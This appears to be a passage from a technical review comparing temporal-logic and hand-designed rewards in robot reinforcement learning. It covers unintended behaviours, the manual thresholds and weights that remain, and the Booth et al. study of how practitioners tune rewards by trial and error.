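Most evidence of unintended behaviour is anecdotal. Only two of the seven studies, on the eight HPRS tasks and on Barkour, measured aspects of behaviour beyond success for both kinds of reward. Elsewhere, researchers reported odd behaviour they happened to notice. The list below therefore can't show which kind of reward causes more unintended behaviour. It also includes two cases from comparisons among logical rewards.

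| Behaviour | Robot | Reward | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts sideways while balancing | Cart-pole | Hand-designed | Reported, not plotted |
| Never learns when to open the gripper | Baxter arm | Hand-designed | Ten failed placements |
| Keeps trotting at high speed | Barkour | Hand-designed | Labelled foot contacts |
| Stays safe but never reaches the target | Lander, ant, humanoid | TLTL | Counted over 500 episodes per task |
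| Quivers | Baxter arm | TLTL | Seen by the researchers |
| Stops at the halfway region | Cart-pole | Reward machine | Some of ten agents |
| Goes nowhere and ends every run unsafely | Hopper | Averaged robustness | Counted over 100 runs |
| Bounces at walking speed | Barkour | STL written by GPT-5.5 | Seen in videos |

Missing requirements caused problems with both temporal-logic and hand-designed rewards. The arm quivered because its formula had no limit on effort, and the hand-crafted Barkour reward had no term for changing gait. A formula makes such a gap easier to find because a reader can check the requirements one by one, but someone still has to think of the missing one. Adding it as a weighted term would also fix the problem, but would introduce another weight to tune.

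The cart stopped halfway because it earned a reward for every step it waited there. Temporal-logic rewards and hand-designed rewards can both cause this behaviour whenever a person sets the reward for each step in an intermediate stage.

### What people still set by hand

The logical rewards removed some manual choices and kept others. This table sorts the choices that people made for the logical reward in each of the seven studies:

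| Logical reward | Thresholds | Scaling of predicates | Window length | Priority order | Weights or smoothing | Training devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLTL, toast | Regions, gripper limits | Gripper rescaled by hand | – | – | – | Toaster removed |
| Automaton, disks | 5 cm | – | – | – | – | Random starting stage, demonstrations |
| BHNR, cart-pole and quadrotor | Speed, angle, distance | – | 15 and 100 steps | – | – | – |
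| HPRS, eight tasks | Comfort limits, goal areas | Largest possible shortfalls | – | Safety, target, comfort | – | Randomised simulator |
| STL sum, three cars | Gaps, waiting times | – | – | – | Weights in the sum | Safety shield |
| Reward machine | Events and their durations | – | – | – | A reward for each move | Rule that ends stuck episodes |
| STL, Barkour | Fitted to expert runs | Scales for tanh | 24 or 30 steps | – | Weights, soft minimum | Training in stages |

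All seven logical rewards needed thresholds, and three also needed weights or a similar set of numbers, so "no weights" is true only of TLTL, BHNR, HPRS and the disk automaton. Six of the seven used some training aid. These aids don't always give the logical reward an advantage. On the Baxter, for example, the policy with the hand-designed reward was also trained without a toaster in the way.

HPRS is the clearest attempt to remove tuning. Berducci and colleagues claim that it improves comfort "without manual parameter tuning", and the ranking does replace the weights. But in the preprint's appendix they list five reward parameters for each driving task and seven each for the lander and the walker. They don't say how they chose the values or whether they tried others first.

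Atasever and colleagues, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, and Singh and Saha described adjusting their formulas or constants after seeing results. Knox and colleagues found the same kind of trial and error among designers of driving rewards.

### A threshold in metres and a weight without units

The best argument for logical rewards on this point is that a person can check a threshold without training anything. In the HPRS lander task, the comfort limit on tilt is π/3, or 60 degrees. Someone familiar with the task could see that this is lax, and landers stayed within it 99% of the time whether or not the reward included the comfort requirements. A person could not have spotted the same problem by looking at a weight of 0.25 on tilt.

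The weights in a reward set trade-offs between quantities. In the quadrotor reward that Balakrishnan and Deshmukh borrowed, the weights are 0.004 for distance and 0.0005 for speed, so moving 1 metre per second faster is penalised as much as being 12.5 cm further from the goal. A customer might ask for a drone that arrives within 5 cm, but would hardly ever ask for a particular trade-off between speed and distance.

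However, a threshold can act as a weight once the formula becomes a reward. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kapoor and colleagues required the cart to stay within 0.1 of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees (about 0.21 radians) of upright. With the cart at the centre, the position margin is 0.1 and the angle margin is 0.21 minus the lean of the pole. Robustness is the smaller of the two, so the pole's angle does not affect it until the pole leans by more than about 6 degrees.

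Balakrishnan and Deshmukh allowed the cart to move 0.5 from the centre. If Kapoor and colleagues had used that limit, the angle margin for an upright pole would be smaller than the position margin until the cart had moved about 0.29 from the centre, so the agent would learn mainly from the pole's lean instead of the cart's position. Changing the limit therefore reverses which requirement drives the learning, even though both limits are reasonable readings of "stay near the centre" and neither formula contains a weight.

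A threshold that matches the real requirement can also make training fail, as the higher thresholds did for Singh and Saha's hopper. The designer then has to choose between a threshold that matches the requirement and one that works as a reward.

### How practitioners tune rewards

The case for logical rewards assumes that people are bad at writing rewards by hand. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. Three of the researchers had also worked on the audit of driving rewards, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

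The experiments used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and some walls block the way. At every step the agent can move, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

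Booth and colleagues ran one-hour sessions with thirty people, all of whom had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed an in-depth course that covered it. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each participant chose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and trained at least three agents. Participants were paid $40 and promised another $10 if their final agent ranked in the top ten.

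To test a participant's reward, Booth and colleagues computed its optimal policy and checked whether that policy was also optimal for the original task. 83% of the rewards passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. A perfect learner trained on any of the other 53% would have learned the wrong behaviour on at least one map.

One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking sounds sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller grid, and the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way. It earns about 2.7 on the walk and about 10 while it eats until it gets thirsty, then loses 9 on the walk back. That is 3.7 over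 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, less than the 0.3 per step it gets for drinking.

Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. Giving the cart 2 points per step for waiting at the halfway region is the same mistake.

Almost all participants (97%) added guidance to the plain reward for not being hungry, although any of the available algorithms could learn without it. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

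These percentages may not carry over to robots. The study used one toy task and one-hour sessions, while engineers can spend weeks on a robot's reward. But a robot's reward usually has more terms than the four numbers in this study, which leaves more room for mistakes.

### Tuning a reward to one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also asked whether a reward that works well with one algorithm works well with another. They trained simple Q-learning agents ten times on each of 5,196 rewards, then repeated the experiment with other discount factors and learning rates. In each experiment, they ranked the rewards by how often the agents were not hungry during training.

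They compared two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Change in the set-up | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
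| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO to double DQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C to double DQN | 107 | −0.01 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that the two set-ups agree on which of two rewards is better about 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. One reward gave −1 in every state except the best one, where it gave 0.1. Over 1,000 runs, agents trained with this reward were not hungry for about 3% of training steps with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 24% with 0.8.

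The 5,196 rewards came from a grid of values, so they include many that no engineer would use. The 107 rewards in the algorithm tests are more realistic, because participants wrote them and they all passed the test with the food and water close together. But with so few rewards, most of those correlations can't be distinguished from zero, and some of the true correlations could be moderate.

Participants often abandoned a better reward. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and whose final one was valid on the easy maps, 15 (68%) had earlier tried one that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms, meaning 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes. That averages only 4 steps per 200-step episode, and each final reward could lose in any of several comparisons, so the 68% probably overstates the problem. Some gaps were large, though, and one participant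 dropped a reward that scored about 138,000 with double DQN for one that scored about 1,000.

These results matter for every row of the first table. The learning settings in the HPRS study suited the expert rewards. But researchers moved the quadrotor reward and, in one test, the hand-crafted Barkour reward to a new training set-up, which put them at a disadvantage and could alone explain some of their poor results.

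The TLTL reward's failures with SAC and PPO suggest that the performance of logical rewards also depends on the learning algorithm. Each study therefore compared two combinations of reward and algorithm, and a different algorithm could change which reward performed better.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the true problem and one that can be tuned freely as a setting of the learning algorithm. A specification could state the true problem even when the algorithm learns from a hand-designed reward. Booth and colleagues also suggest that reward machines might help people encode tasks correctly, but did not test this.

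### Design effort

The claim that logical rewards save work rests mostly on the number of weights to tune. The papers on the toast task, BHNR and HPRS don't report the time spent on the specification or on the rival reward. Li and colleagues say the TLTL reward is convenient for the designer, and Berducci and colleagues say HPRS relieves the engineer of shaping rewards by hand, but neither group measured the effort involved. Such a measurement would also have to include the time spent normalising the gripper predicates or choosing the comfort limits.

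The sessions in the Hungry Thirsty study could be adapted to measure effort. Half the participants would write a specification and half a reward, with the same time limit and the same test on all the maps. The experiment could also show whether specifications fail less often than rewards, which isn't obvious.

For instance, a participant might write "always, if hungry, eventually not hungry within 10 steps". When the food and water are three steps apart, a thirsty agent at the food can walk to the water, drink, walk back and eat in 8 steps. When they are nine steps apart, the same trip takes 20 steps, so no policy can meet the limit once the agent gets thirsty. The agent could usually meet a limit of 30 steps on the far map, but on the near map that limit would let it stay hungry much longer than necessary. The participant would have to know the maps to choose a limit, as the people who wrote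 rewards did.
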